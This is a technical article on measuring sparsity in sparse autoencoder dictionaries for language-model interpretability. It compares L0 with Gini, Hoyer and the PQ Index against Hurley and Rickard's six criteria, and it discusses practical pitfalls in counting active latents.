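# Measuring the Sparsity of Sparse Dictionaries: L0 and Its Alternatives

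## Sparse dictionaries and the uses of a sparsity figure

A sparse dictionary is a large set of directions in a neural network's activation space, such that a weighted sum of only a few of them approximates any one activation. In a language model, an activation is the vector of numbers computed for each token (a word or piece of a word) at each layer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour, build these dictionaries because single neurons are hard to read. Neurons are often polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated concepts. The common explanation is superposition: the network represents more features (concepts or directions that it uses) than it has dimensions, so the directions for those features overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*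 that older methods such as principal component analysis return at most as many directions as the activation has dimensions, which is too few if superposition holds.

The usual way to learn a larger set is with a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* used one to decompose a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. The method needs only unlabelled activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that it takes orders of magnitude less computing power than training the network under study.

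### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE takes an activation $x$ with $n$ entries and computes a code $z$ with $D$ entries, where $D$, the dictionary width, is normally much larger than $n$. It then rebuilds the activation from the code:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first equation is the encoder. It multiplies the activation by a matrix of learned weights, adds a bias, and passes the result through a non-linearity $\sigma$ that sets most entries to zero. Each entry of the code is a latent, and a latent fires on a token when its value is above zero. The second equation is the decoder, which is linear: column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that belongs to latent $i$, and the latent adds that direction to the reconstruction in proportion to its value. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error,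 in many designs together with a sparsity penalty $S$ of weight $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda S(z)$$

For example, the activation $x = (3,\ 0.5)$ might be encoded with four latents whose directions are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$, $(-1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The encoder computes the dot product of $x$ with each direction and subtracts 2 from the last product, which gives 3, 0.5, −3 and 0.2. If $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the code is $z = (3,\ 0.5,\ 0,\ 0.2)$. The reconstruction is the sum of the directions weighted by the code, $\hat{x} = (3.12,\ 0.66)$, which has a squared error of 0.04. Three of the four latents are active, but the reconstruction would be exact without the fourth.

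The main families of SAE differ in how they get their zeros.

- ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty add the sum of the code's absolute values to the loss, which pushes weak latents to zero (and shrinks the strong ones as well).
- TopK dictionaries, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to GPT-4, keep the $k$ largest values for each token and set the rest to zero.
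- BatchTopK dictionaries, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the $b \times k$ largest values across a batch of $b$ tokens, so that one token can have more active latents than another; after training, a single global threshold replaces the selection by batch.
- JumpReLU dictionaries, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, learn a threshold for each latent, set any value below it to zero, and leave larger values as they are.

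In the toy example, TopK with $k = 2$ and a JumpReLU threshold of 0.3 both remove the stray 0.2. TopK with $k = 1$ also removes the 0.5, which raises the squared error to 0.25.

### L0 and the sparsity–fidelity frontier

L0 is the number of non-zero entries in a code. It is 3 for the ReLU code above, 2 after TopK with $k = 2$, and 1 with $k = 1$. The figure that papers report is almost always the mean over $N$ tokens:

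$$\text{mean } L_0 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \|z(x_t)\|_0$$

In a TopK dictionary, the trainer sets this number directly. In a ReLU or JumpReLU dictionary, it results from training, and the trainer adjusts it by changing $\lambda$. Rajamanoharan and colleagues computed it on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, excluding padding, start-of-sequence and end-of-sequence tokens.

A dictionary can reach a low L0 by reconstructing activations poorly, so L0 means little without a measure of fidelity. The sparsity–fidelity frontier is the curve of the best reconstruction reached at each level of sparsity. To draw it, Rajamanoharan and colleagues fixed an architecture and a width, trained a series of dictionaries with different values of $\lambda$ or $k$, and plotted fidelity against mean L0. Their main fidelity measure was the increase in the language model's prediction loss when the reconstruction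 replaces the real activation in the forward pass. They also reported the fraction of variance that the reconstruction leaves unexplained.

The choice of fidelity measure can greatly affect how good a dictionary looks. Many papers report "loss recovered", which is 0% if the model predicts no better with the reconstruction than with a vector of zeros, and 100% if it predicts as well as with the original activation. Zeros are such a bad substitute for an activation that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 dictionary, with 16 million latents, scored 98.2%, but the model's loss with the reconstruction in place was about what one would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

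Width also matters because a wider dictionary offers more directions to choose from, so it can reach a lower error with the same number of active latents. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which an infinitely wide dictionary with $k = 1$ could have a latent for every possible activation. It would reconstruct perfectly at an L0 of 1 but have no structure worth studying.

### Three uses of a sparsity figure

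A sparsity penalty in the loss needs a gradient, a direction in which training can adjust the weights. L0 does not provide one, because the count stays constant under small changes and then jumps. The standard substitute is the L1 penalty, which *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes as the convex relaxation of an L0 objective that is NP-hard to optimise. The ReLU code above has an L1 norm of 3.7 and an L0 of 3, and the two need not rise or fall together.

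Rajamanoharan and colleagues found a way to train on L0 itself. A small change in a threshold affects the count only for tokens whose value lies right at the threshold. The count for a single token jumps, but the average over many tokens changes smoothly, and they estimate its slope from tokens whose values fall in a narrow window around the threshold. The same method can penalize the distance from a chosen L0 instead of penalizing every active latent.

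Papers that propose a new architecture usually claim that the new dictionary reconstructs better at equal L0. This claim requires the dictionaries compared to have the same L0. Bussmann and colleagues complain that earlier comparisons used the JumpReLU dictionaries closest to a target L0, and so compared dictionaries of significantly different sparsity. Even a well-matched pair is weak evidence. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) ran *SAEBench*, a suite of eight evaluations, on more than 200 SAEs, and they recommend training each method at several values of L0 between 20 and 200. Many of the suite's scores correlate strongly with sparsity, so in a comparison at one point, a difference in L0 can look like a difference in quality.

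Researchers also often use L0 to choose which dictionary in a series to use. For a study with human raters, Rajamanoharan and colleagues picked the dictionaries with a mean L0 closest to 20, 75 and 150. Karvonen and colleagues found no value that was best for every task and suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that there is a correct L0, below which a dictionary's latents mix several features. Choosing a dictionary by its L0 assumes that some values are better than others for a reason other than reconstruction, which is in some tension with frontier plots, which treat L0 as a free parameter with no right value.

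### Four things to want from sparsity

The simplest reason to want few active latents is brevity. Someone who wants to know what a dictionary has detected in one token has 50 descriptions to read if 50 latents are active, and nobody will read them all if there are 500. It also helps if each latent is inactive on most text, so that its firing is informative, and if each can be understood on its own. *Position* (2025), a paper on using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, similarly defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. Such a latent is usually called monosemantic.

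The most ambitious aim is to recover the features that the network itself uses. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* mentions the distant hope of a complete list of a model's features, which could guarantee the absence of dangerous behaviour such as deception. Sparsity is supposed to help because of what *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (2023) calls the sparsity hypothesis, that only a few features are active in any input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". If activations are sums of a few directions, a method that looks for such sums has some chance of finding the right directions.

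Karvonen and colleagues organise their benchmark around a similar set of goals (concept detection, interpretability, reconstruction and the separation of independent concepts). These goals do not include a low count of active latents. They call the sparsity–fidelity curve "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an SAE.

### Sparsity per token and sparsity per latent

Brevity and selectivity sound like the same thing, and they are easy to confuse because both count zeros. Imagine a table with one row for each token and one column for each latent, and a mark wherever a latent fires. L0 counts the marks in a row. The firing frequency of a latent, $p_i$, is the fraction of rows that have a mark in its column. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, list the two as separate measures. Since one can count all the marks by rows or by columns, a simple identity links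 them:

$$\text{mean } L_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{D} p_i$$

For a given width, mean L0 determines how often latents fire on average, but not how much that frequency varies between latents. If $D$ is 10,000 and mean L0 is 20, the average latent fires on 0.2% of tokens. Every latent might fire on one token in 500, or the same 20 latents might fire on every token while the other 9,980 never fire. If the firings in the first dictionary are spread evenly across tokens, both dictionaries have an L0 of 20 on every token, and a reader of either would have 20 descriptions to read for each token. In the second dictionary, though, they would be the same 20 each time, so which latents fire would provide no information about the text.

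### How the aims come apart

A worse dictionary can have a better sparsity figure, as a small example shows. Suppose a network has one direction for "mammal" and another at right angles to it for "pig", and uses both at full strength whenever a token refers to a pig. In a sample of 100 tokens, 20 refer to mammals, and 5 of those refer to pigs. Two dictionaries can reconstruct these activations without error.

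| Dictionary | Latents, with firing frequency | Mean L0 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "mammal" (20%), "pig" (5%) | 0.25 | 0 |
| B | "mammal other than a pig" (15%), "pig" (5%) | 0.20 | 0 |

In dictionary B, the direction of the "pig" latent is the sum of the network's two directions, so that latent alone can reconstruct pig tokens. B has fewer active latents per token, and its more general latent is more selective than the one in A. A training loss that combines reconstruction error with L0 will therefore be lower for B. But B is harder to understand and matches the network less closely. A person who looked at the dogs and whales that activate its first latent would label it "mammal", and would be wrong about a quarter of the mammals. Karvonen and colleagues describe this pattern, called feature absorption, in trained SAEs, where a latent for words that start with S might fire on 95%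 of such words and miss an arbitrary 5%.

Understanding a latent is also different from recovering a feature. Suppose a network has separate features for pigs and mammals, but pigs are the only mammals in the text. A single latent would be enough to represent both features, and "pig" would describe it perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that when two features always occur together, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Recovering features can also conflict with selectivity. If the network uses a feature on half of all tokens, a faithful dictionary needs a latent that fires that often.

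Trained dictionaries show similar conflicts. Gao and colleagues found that a higher L0 makes latents harder to explain by simple token patterns. But it also makes a single latent that tracks a known concept, such as sentiment, easier to find, and it concentrates the effects of removing one latent more on a few of the model's outputs. All of these trends stop holding when L0 approaches the dimension of the activation. Whether a change in L0 is an improvement therefore depends on what the sparsity is for.

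Recovery is the hardest of the four aims to check, because nobody knows the true features of a language model. One way to check it is to use synthetic data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generate activations from features they choose, so they also know the true L0, the average number of those features active per sample. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses a larger synthetic model, with about 16,000 known features, to test whether six of the SAEBench evaluations track a dictionary's real quality.

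For real networks the evidence is indirect. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that several sparse codes can represent the same activation equally well even when the dictionary is fixed, so good reconstruction at a low L0 does not single out one solution. Retraining the same kind of dictionary from a different random seed can show how much this matters. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) did this on DINOv2, a vision model. In one set of runs at an L0 of 32, TopK and BatchTopK both explained 96% of the variance, but TopK scored 0.90 for consistency between seeds and BatchTopK 0.83. Latents that change with the seed are poor candidates for the network's own features. Agreement between seeds is weaker evidence that latents are the network's own features, because two runs can make the same mistake, such as absorption, which the loss rewards in every run.

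## Choosing the properties a sparsity measure should have

Before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder, signal processing researchers were using dozens of sparsity measures that gave conflicting results. One way to choose among measures is to decide first how one should behave in simple cases, then discard those that behave differently. Hurley and Rickard (2008) did this for fifteen common measures in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*. They started from the intuition that a vector is sparse if a few of its entries contain most of its energy. L0 differs because it ignores how large the non-zero entries are.

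### Six criteria, mostly from economics

A sparse vector resembles a very unequal distribution of wealth, so Hurley and Rickard took four of their criteria from a 1920 paper by the economist Hugh Dalton on measuring income inequality. The other two, Bill Gates and Babies, come from a 2004 paper on speech signals by Rickard and Fallon. In the table, $c$ is a vector of non-negative entries, $S$ is a measure that is larger for sparser vectors, and $\parallel$ joins two vectors end to end.

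| Criterion | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Moving value from a larger entry to a smaller one, without reversing their order, lowers sparsity | $S(\dots, c_i-\alpha, \dots, c_j+\alpha, \dots) < S(c)$ if $c_i > c_j$ and $0<\alpha<\frac{c_i-c_j}{2}$ |
| Scaling | Multiplying every entry by the same positive number changes nothing | $S(\alpha c) = S(c)$ for $\alpha>0$ |
| Rising Tide | Adding the same positive amount to every entry lowers sparsity, unless all entries are equal | $S(c+\alpha) < S(c)$ for $\alpha>0$ |
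| Cloning | Joining a vector to copies of itself changes nothing | $S(c) = S(c \parallel c) = S(c \parallel c \parallel c) = \dots$ |
| Bill Gates | Once an entry is large enough, any further growth in it raises sparsity | For each $i$ there is a $\beta>0$ such that $S(\dots, c_i+\beta+\alpha, \dots) > S(\dots, c_i+\beta, \dots)$ for all $\alpha>0$ |
| Babies | Appending a zero raises sparsity | $S(c \parallel 0) > S(c)$ |

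Dalton proposed a version of Scaling in which multiplying all incomes by a constant should reduce inequality. Later work replaced this with the rule that it should leave inequality unchanged.

Hurley and Rickard prove two theorems about how the criteria overlap. The first is that Robin Hood and Scaling together imply Bill Gates. Moving a fraction $\Delta$ of every other entry to the largest entry raises sparsity, because each transfer is a Robin Hood step in reverse. Multiplying the whole vector by $1/(1-\Delta)$ then restores the smaller entries to their original values and leaves the largest one bigger than before. By Scaling, this multiplication doesn't change sparsity, so the vector with the larger top entry is sparser than the original.

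The second theorem is that Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning together imply Babies. To prove it, we start with $N+1$ copies of a vector that has $N$ entries, which by Cloning are as sparse as one copy. We then divide each entry of one copy equally among the matching entries of the others, leaving $N$ zeros. These are reverse Robin Hood steps again, so sparsity rises. Rescaling gives $N$ copies of the original vector and $N$ zeros, which by Cloning are as sparse as one copy with one zero appended.

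Robin Hood and Scaling also imply Rising Tide by a similar argument, although the paper treats it as independent. Adding a constant to every entry and then rescaling the vector to its old total moves every entry the same fraction of the way towards the mean. Transfers from entries above the mean to entries below it would do the same. So a measure satisfies all six properties if it satisfies Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning, which economists call the transfer principle, scale invariance and population invariance. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a handbook, describes a family of inequality indices that have all three.

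### Which measures pass

The main result of the comparison is a table of passes and failures. These are the rows that matter most for sparse dictionaries:

| Measure | Robin Hood | Scaling | Rising Tide | Cloning | Bill Gates | Babies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, as the number of zeros | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Thresholded L0, as the number of entries at or below ε | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
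| L1, negated | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Lp with p < 1, negated | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Kurtosis, $\sum c_j^4 / (\sum c_j^2)^2$ | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Shannon entropy | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Hoyer | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Gini | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The paper's table defines L0 as the number of zeros, so a higher value means a sparser vector. Appending a zero increases this count by one, so L0 passes Babies. SAE papers instead count the non-zero entries, which appending a zero doesn't change. L0 in their sense passes only Scaling.

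For most of the criteria L0 fails, the problem is that it stays the same when it should change. A Robin Hood transfer that turns (0, 1, 3, 5) into (0, 2, 3, 4) should strictly reduce sparsity, but both vectors have three non-zero entries. If the transfer goes to an entry that was zero, L0 rises, correctly indicating a loss of sparsity. Adding a positive constant to every entry leaves L0 unchanged only if all the entries are already active. An SAE code has thousands of zeros, which would all become non-zero, so L0 would rise by thousands. Cloning is the only criterion under which L0 changes when it should stay the same, because duplicating a vector doubles its non-zeros along with its zeros.

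Hurley and Rickard's table credits entropy with too few properties. They compute entropy from each entry's share of the total energy, and rescaling the vector doesn't change those shares, so entropy should pass Scaling. They also omit the minus sign it needs, since entropy is higher for vectors that are more spread out. If entropy is computed from each entry's share of the sum and negated, it passes everything except Cloning and Babies. The table also wrongly lists the ratio of the L2 norm to the L1 norm as failing Rising Tide. Hoyer's measure passes Rising Tide, and at a fixed vector length it is an increasing function of that ratio, so the two must pass or fail together.

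In the 2008 preprint, the Gini index is the only measure that passes all six. The abstract of the journal version from 2009 adds a second, the pq-mean with $p \le 1$ and $q > 1$. Since then the list has grown. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks from a Sparsity Perspective*, wanted to estimate how many of a network's weights one can remove, and proposed the PQ Index. For a vector of length $D$ and $p < q$, it is

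$$I_{p,q}(c) = 1 - D^{\frac{1}{q}-\frac{1}{p}}\,\frac{\|c\|_p}{\|c\|_q}$$

They prove that it meets all six criteria. The ratio of two norms makes it satisfy Scaling, and the factor in $D$ makes it satisfy Cloning.

The six criteria rule out many measures, but infinitely many still satisfy them. *A Generalised Differential Framework for Measuring Signal Sparsity* (Maronidis, Chatzilari and colleagues, 2016) constructs an infinite family of such measures, one for each value of a parameter called the order. The Gini index is the measure of order one. In the paper's experiments on reconstructing compressed signals, the best order depended on the type of data, its sparsity and the degree of compression.

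Others have asked what all acceptable measures have in common. Eamaz, Yeganegi and Soltanalian (2022), in *On the Building Blocks of Sparsity Measures*, conclude that any measure satisfying proper sparsity axioms must be built from vector norms. *Constructing Measures of Sparsity* proposes the broadest definition that still produces the measures useful in practice. Neither result would help in choosing between, say, Gini and PQ for a particular dictionary.

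### The Gini index in a wide dictionary

To compute the Gini index of a code with $D$ latents, sort the values from smallest to largest, $c_{(1)} \le \dots \le c_{(D)}$, and apply

$$G(c) = 1 - 2\sum_{j=1}^{D} \frac{c_{(j)}}{\|c\|_1}\cdot\frac{D-j+\frac{1}{2}}{D}$$

For the code (0, 0, 1, 3), the two active latents have shares of 0.25 and 0.75 of the total. Their rank weights are 1.5/4 = 0.375 and 0.5/4 = 0.125. The sum is 0.25 × 0.375 + 0.75 × 0.125 = 0.1875, and the index is 1 − 2 × 0.1875 = 0.625.

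Adding one dead latent, which never fires, changes the code to (0, 0, 0, 1, 3). The weights fall to 0.3 and 0.1, and the index rises to 0.70, even though the same two latents are active at the same values and the reconstruction is unchanged.

An equivalent definition makes it easier to see why. The Gini index is the expected difference between two randomly drawn incomes, divided by twice the mean income, as *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* puts it. In a code with $k$ active latents there are only three sorts of pair to consider. Two inactive latents have no difference. Pairs of one active and one inactive latent contribute exactly $1-k/D$ in total, whatever the active values are. Pairs of active latents contribute $k/D$ times $G_{\text{act}}$, the Gini index of the active values alone. Adding these up gives

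$$G = 1 - \frac{k}{D}\,(1 - G_{\text{act}})$$

If all $k$ active latents have the same value, $G_{\text{act}}$ is zero and the Gini index is $1-k/D$. Unequal values raise the index, so it is close to 1 for any dictionary much wider than its L0. At a width of 65,536, codes with 20 to 200 active latents all score between 0.9969 and 1.

The other normalised measures also depend on width. For a vector with $k$ equal nonzero values and zeros elsewhere, Hoyer's measure is $(\sqrt{D}-\sqrt{k})/(\sqrt{D}-1)$, and the PQ Index with $p=1$ and $q=2$ is $1-\sqrt{k/D}$.

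| Active latents, all equal | Width | Gini | Hoyer | PQ Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16,384 | 0.9969 | 0.952 | 0.945 |
| 200 | 16,384 | 0.9878 | 0.897 | 0.890 |
| 50 | 65,536 | 0.9992 | 0.976 | 0.972 |
| 200 | 65,536 | 0.9969 | 0.948 | 0.945 |

A dictionary four times as wide can have four times as many active latents and get the same Gini index and PQ Index. By these measures, a dictionary of 16 million latents could have nearly 49,000 active on a token and be as sparse as the one in the first row.

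No measure can avoid this while meeting all six criteria. Consider again a code with $k$ equal active latents out of $D$. Under Cloning, it must score the same as $2k$ out of $2D$ or $3k$ out of $3D$, so (given Scaling) the score can depend only on the fraction $k/D$. Under Babies, the score must rise as that fraction falls. The measure must therefore rank such codes by the fraction of latents that are active, not the number.

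That does no harm when every vector has the same length, and Gini is already used for neural networks in such settings. *H-Sets* (2026) applies it to attribution vectors, which record how much each input to an image classifier contributed to the output. *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025) applies it to the activations of reinforcement-learning agents and associates high values with better interpretability. *H-Sets* gives the score of a vector with a single non-zero entry as 1. The exact value is $1-1/D$, but the difference is negligible when comparing explanations of equally large images. Gini would be similarly harmless for comparing SAEs of the same width, though its values would be awkward to read because they would contain so many nines.

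### Whether a dictionary user should want each criterion

*Research on Sparsity Measures for Rotating Machinery Health Monitoring* (2022) presents the six criteria as properties that an ideal sparsity measure is generally believed to need. But Hurley and Rickard were thinking of signals, whereas a person has to interpret the latents in a dictionary.

**Scaling** is a reasonable property to require because activations differ in size between layers and models, and researchers often rescale them before training. A sparsity figure that changed with the units would be hard to compare across papers. In the toy example, doubling every value in the ReLU code (3, 0.5, 0, 0.2) raises its L1 norm from 3.7 to 7.4 and its thresholded L0, with a cutoff of 0.3, from 2 to 3, while L0 stays at 3.

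Maronidis and colleagues defend the principle with a vector of five entries that all equal $10^{-10}$, which they count as completely non-sparse because every entry matters equally. A dictionary user might object that five such latents would contribute practically nothing to the reconstruction of a normal activation. That seems right, but it depends on the latents' size relative to the activation, and a change of units would rescale the activation too. Codes with no active latents are a more practical difficulty. L0 is 0 for such a code, but Gini and the PQ Index require dividing by zero. Diao and colleagues note that one can call an all-zero vector sparse, because it has no important entries, or dense, because its energy is evenly distributed. Anyone who averages Gini over tokens would have to decide how to handle tokens with no active latents.

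The Scaling property also covers only multiplying the whole code by a common factor. One can triple the value of a single latent and shrink its decoder direction to a third of its length without changing any reconstruction. Doing this to the weaker active latent in (0, 0, 1, 3) changes the code to (0, 0, 3, 3) and lowers Gini from 0.625 to 0.5, but leaves L0 at 2. So a measure that depends on the sizes of values makes sense only if all decoder directions have the same length.

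The Robin Hood property, which says that shifting magnitude from a larger activation to a smaller one reduces sparsity, is also reasonable if large values matter more than small ones. A reader can understand most of a reconstruction from one description when one of two active latents accounts for nearly all of it, but needs both descriptions when the two contribute equally. For someone who intends to read about every active latent regardless, the shift makes no difference, and L0 is correct not to change.

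The criterion also fixes only the direction of the change. Statisticians disagree about how much a transfer should count. *Two Tunable Gini-Type Measures with U-Statistic Estimation* (Vila and Saulo, 2025) introduces two families of indices with parameters that regulate the influence of disparities, and the classical Gini coefficient is their limiting case. In a wide dictionary, Gini satisfies Robin Hood by a very small margin. With 50 active latents out of 65,536, going from equal active values to very unequal ones ($G_{\text{act}} = 0.5$) raises the index by less than 0.0004. A change in unevenness can also cancel a change in the count. The codes (0, 3, 3) and (1, 1, 4) have the same Gini index, and still do if the same number of zeros is added to each, although the first has two active latents and the second has three.

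**Rising Tide** requires that adding a constant to every latent lower the measured sparsity. The requirement is harmless but adds almost nothing, because the constant would make the whole dictionary fire at once, which is obviously less sparse.

The **Bill Gates** criterion is more questionable. A measure that satisfies it will report a token as sparser merely because one latent has an extreme value. For example, if the larger value in (0, 0, 1, 3) grows to 30, the Gini index rises from 0.625 to 0.73, but the smaller latent is still active and may be the one a researcher is looking for.

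**Cloning** is the criterion that Hurley and Rickard call "somewhat controversial". Duplicating every latent in a dictionary and halving the values leaves the reconstructions unchanged, but the code (0, 0, 1, 3) becomes (0, 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5). There are then four active latents to read instead of two, and the extra two are redundant. L0 doubles, as it should, while Gini stays at 0.625.

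Hurley and Rickard defend Cloning by arguing that a sparsity measure should converge as one draws more entries from the same distribution. When they tested measures on growing sets of numbers from a Poisson distribution, only kurtosis, Hoyer and Gini converged. The argument works for tokens, which are a sample, so a latent's firing frequency should not depend on whether one evaluates it on one million tokens or two. It does not carry over to latents, because the width of a dictionary is a design decision, and a wider dictionary is a different object, not a larger sample of the same one. Some later work does without the criterion. *Sparsity Measure of a Network Graph* (2016) proposes an index, checks it against all six criteria, and gives a counterexample showing that the index fails Cloning.

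**Babies** is hard to defend when widths differ. Dead latents waste memory and are a common symptom of training gone wrong, yet each one improves the score under this criterion. Gao and colleagues found that their dictionaries generally got better with more latents, on measures such as how well single latents track known concepts. That is weak support for Babies, because the finding was about trained latents and Babies gives the same credit for latents that do nothing. Reporting the width next to the sparsity figure is simpler. Width could even reasonably count against a dictionary, since it takes more bits to say which latents are active when there are more to choose from.

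For comparing dictionaries of different widths, it would make more sense to require instead that adding a dead latent leaves the measure unchanged and that cloning a code doubles it. L0 meets both requirements, as does the Gini index if its normalisation is removed by computing $D(1-G)$. So does $\|c\|_1^2/\|c\|_2^2$, which Lopes, in *Compressed Sensing without Sparsity Assumptions*, describes as a "soft" measure of sparsity for signals whose entries are never exactly zero. All three equal $k$ when $k$ latents are active at the same value, whatever the width.

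L0, $D(1-G)$ and the ratio of the squared L1 norm to the squared L2 norm differ when the nonzero values are unequal. For (0, 0, 1, 3), they are 2, 1.5 and 1.6 respectively. Maronidis and colleagues add continuity to the list of criteria, meaning that a small change in the entries should change the measure only slightly. If noise turned the two zeros in this code into 0.001, L0 would jump from 2 to 4, while the other two measures would barely change.

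## Counting active latents when many activations are near zero

Trained dictionaries often produce activations as small as the 0.001 in the last example, and L0 counts each of them as a full active latent. Two groups that measure the same dictionary can therefore report different L0 values, depending on which tokens they include, what numerical precision they use and which activations they treat as zero.

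### Tokens, precision and the test for zero

Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026) describe their counting procedure in unusual detail in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*. They fine-tuned published SAEs to improve reconstruction without changing L0, so they needed accurate counts. They packed web documents into 128-token windows, each beginning with a start-of-sequence token. Over 4,096,000 tokens, they counted every latent whose activation was not exactly zero, and they excluded special tokens from the average.

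The start-of-sequence token has no text before it, and in many language models its activation is far larger than any other token's. If it had 3,000 active latents and every other token had 50, including it would raise mean L0 from 50 to 73 in windows of 128 tokens, but only to 53 in windows of 1,024. Padding tokens, which fill up short documents, can distort the mean in either direction. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) avoids padding by joining documents end to end.

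Numerical precision matters most for values near zero. Yin and colleagues ran Gemma-2-2B in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two or three significant digits, and two smaller models in 32-bit precision. A latent's pre-activation, the number the encoder computes before the non-linearity, is a sum of hundreds or thousands of products. When the sum is close to zero, the products nearly cancel, and rounding errors in them can change its sign. In a ReLU dictionary, the sign determines whether the latent is active. In a TopK dictionary, rounding errors can change which latents are selected but rarely how many.

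Yin and colleagues count every value that is not exactly zero. Chaudhry and colleagues use a cutoff instead, which gives the thresholded L0:

$$L_0^{(\varepsilon)} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{D} \mathbf{1}\{|z_i| > \varepsilon\}\right]$$

They describe ε only as "a small numerical constant". They also use it to define a dead latent as one whose largest value over 10,000 training steps is no greater than ε. Raising this cutoff would therefore both lower L0 and increase the number of dead latents.

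### Where small values come from

An L1 penalty produces small values even when training works perfectly. For a single latent with a direction of length 1, let $a$ be the value that would reconstruct the activation best. With the penalty, the best value is the $z \ge 0$ that minimises $(a-z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is $z = a - \lambda/2$ if $a$ is greater than $\lambda/2$ and zero otherwise. For $\lambda = 0.4$, an $a$ of 3 becomes 2.8 and an $a$ of 0.21 becomes 0.01, so active values can be arbitrarily close to zero. The penalty also reduces the strong latent by 0.2. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) lists this shrinkage among the biases of L1.

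A penalty on L0 would add $\lambda$ to the loss for any non-zero value, whatever its size. Keeping the latent at its full value $a$ would lower the loss only if $a^2 > \lambda$. For the same $\lambda$ of 0.4, no active value could be smaller than 0.63.

Real encoders only approximate these solutions, but an experiment by Yin and colleagues fits the argument. They replaced ReLU with a trainable function that started out identical to it, then trained the dictionary to reconstruct well at a fixed L0. The function developed a steep jump near zero, so latents that fire tend to have substantial values. On a dictionary for the small language model Pythia-160m with about 120 active latents per token, this reduced the squared error by 35%, compared with 2% from fine-tuning the same dictionary with ReLU. We can't infer how many of the original latents were superfluous, because a jump also corrects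 shrinkage.

JumpReLU dictionaries have such a jump by design. No active value can fall below its latent's threshold, although training may set some thresholds low. TopK has no such minimum. It keeps the $k$-th largest value however small it is, so a token that five latents would describe well still gets $k$ of them if $k$ pre-activations are positive. Chaudhry and colleagues report an L0 of 127.8 for a TopK dictionary with a target of 128. Either a few tokens with too few positive values or a few values below ε would explain the difference. The basic TopK loss does not discourage weak latents within the $k$. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) adds explicit sparsity penalties to TopK dictionaries for image models and applies them to the vector from which TopK selects.

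### L0 in training and L0 in use

BatchTopK's count is fixed only during training. The SAE in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), for instance, has 1,024 latents and $k = 64$, and keeps 32,768 values in each batch of 512 molecules. The project's software tests confirm that the batch mean is exactly 64. That is a good test of the training code, but it does not cover the global threshold that replaces batch selection afterwards. Bussmann and colleagues compute this threshold by averaging the smallest surviving value over a number of batches:

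$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_X\left[\min\{z_{ij}(X) : z_{ij}(X) > 0\}\right]$$

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise estimates a threshold from training statistics and calls the result an equivalent form of BatchTopK. The equivalence is approximate because an average threshold may not keep an average of $k$ values, and new data may contain more large values than the training batches did.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared L0 at test time with $k = 20$, using a separate threshold for each latent. In one layer of the image model CLIP, test-time L0 was between 19.4 and 20.0 for dictionaries up to 16 times as wide as the activation, and 22.9 for one 64 times as wide. Treating all these dictionaries as having an L0 of 20 would ignore about three extra latents per input in the widest one, so a paper should report both $k$ and the L0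 measured with the test-time threshold.

TopK dictionaries can also run with a threshold. The TopK releases that accompany SAEBench include one, set to the mean of the $k$-th largest pre-activation across tokens. Yin and colleagues note that this threshold reproduces the mean L0 but not the number of active latents on each token, and they use exact TopK selection whenever they evaluate these dictionaries.

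A similar gap appears when a loss contains a target L0, because training then needs a smooth approximation of the count. In one of Yin and colleagues' setups, the approximation gave 190 to 209 when the exact L0 was 160, because many inactive latents were within 0.001 of firing. In another run, a different approximation stayed on target even though almost every latent fired on strongly negative pre-activations, so they added a penalty to discourage this. They also measured exact L0 after training and, if it was more than 1% off, adjusted the target and retrained, up to three times.

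### Units for the cutoff

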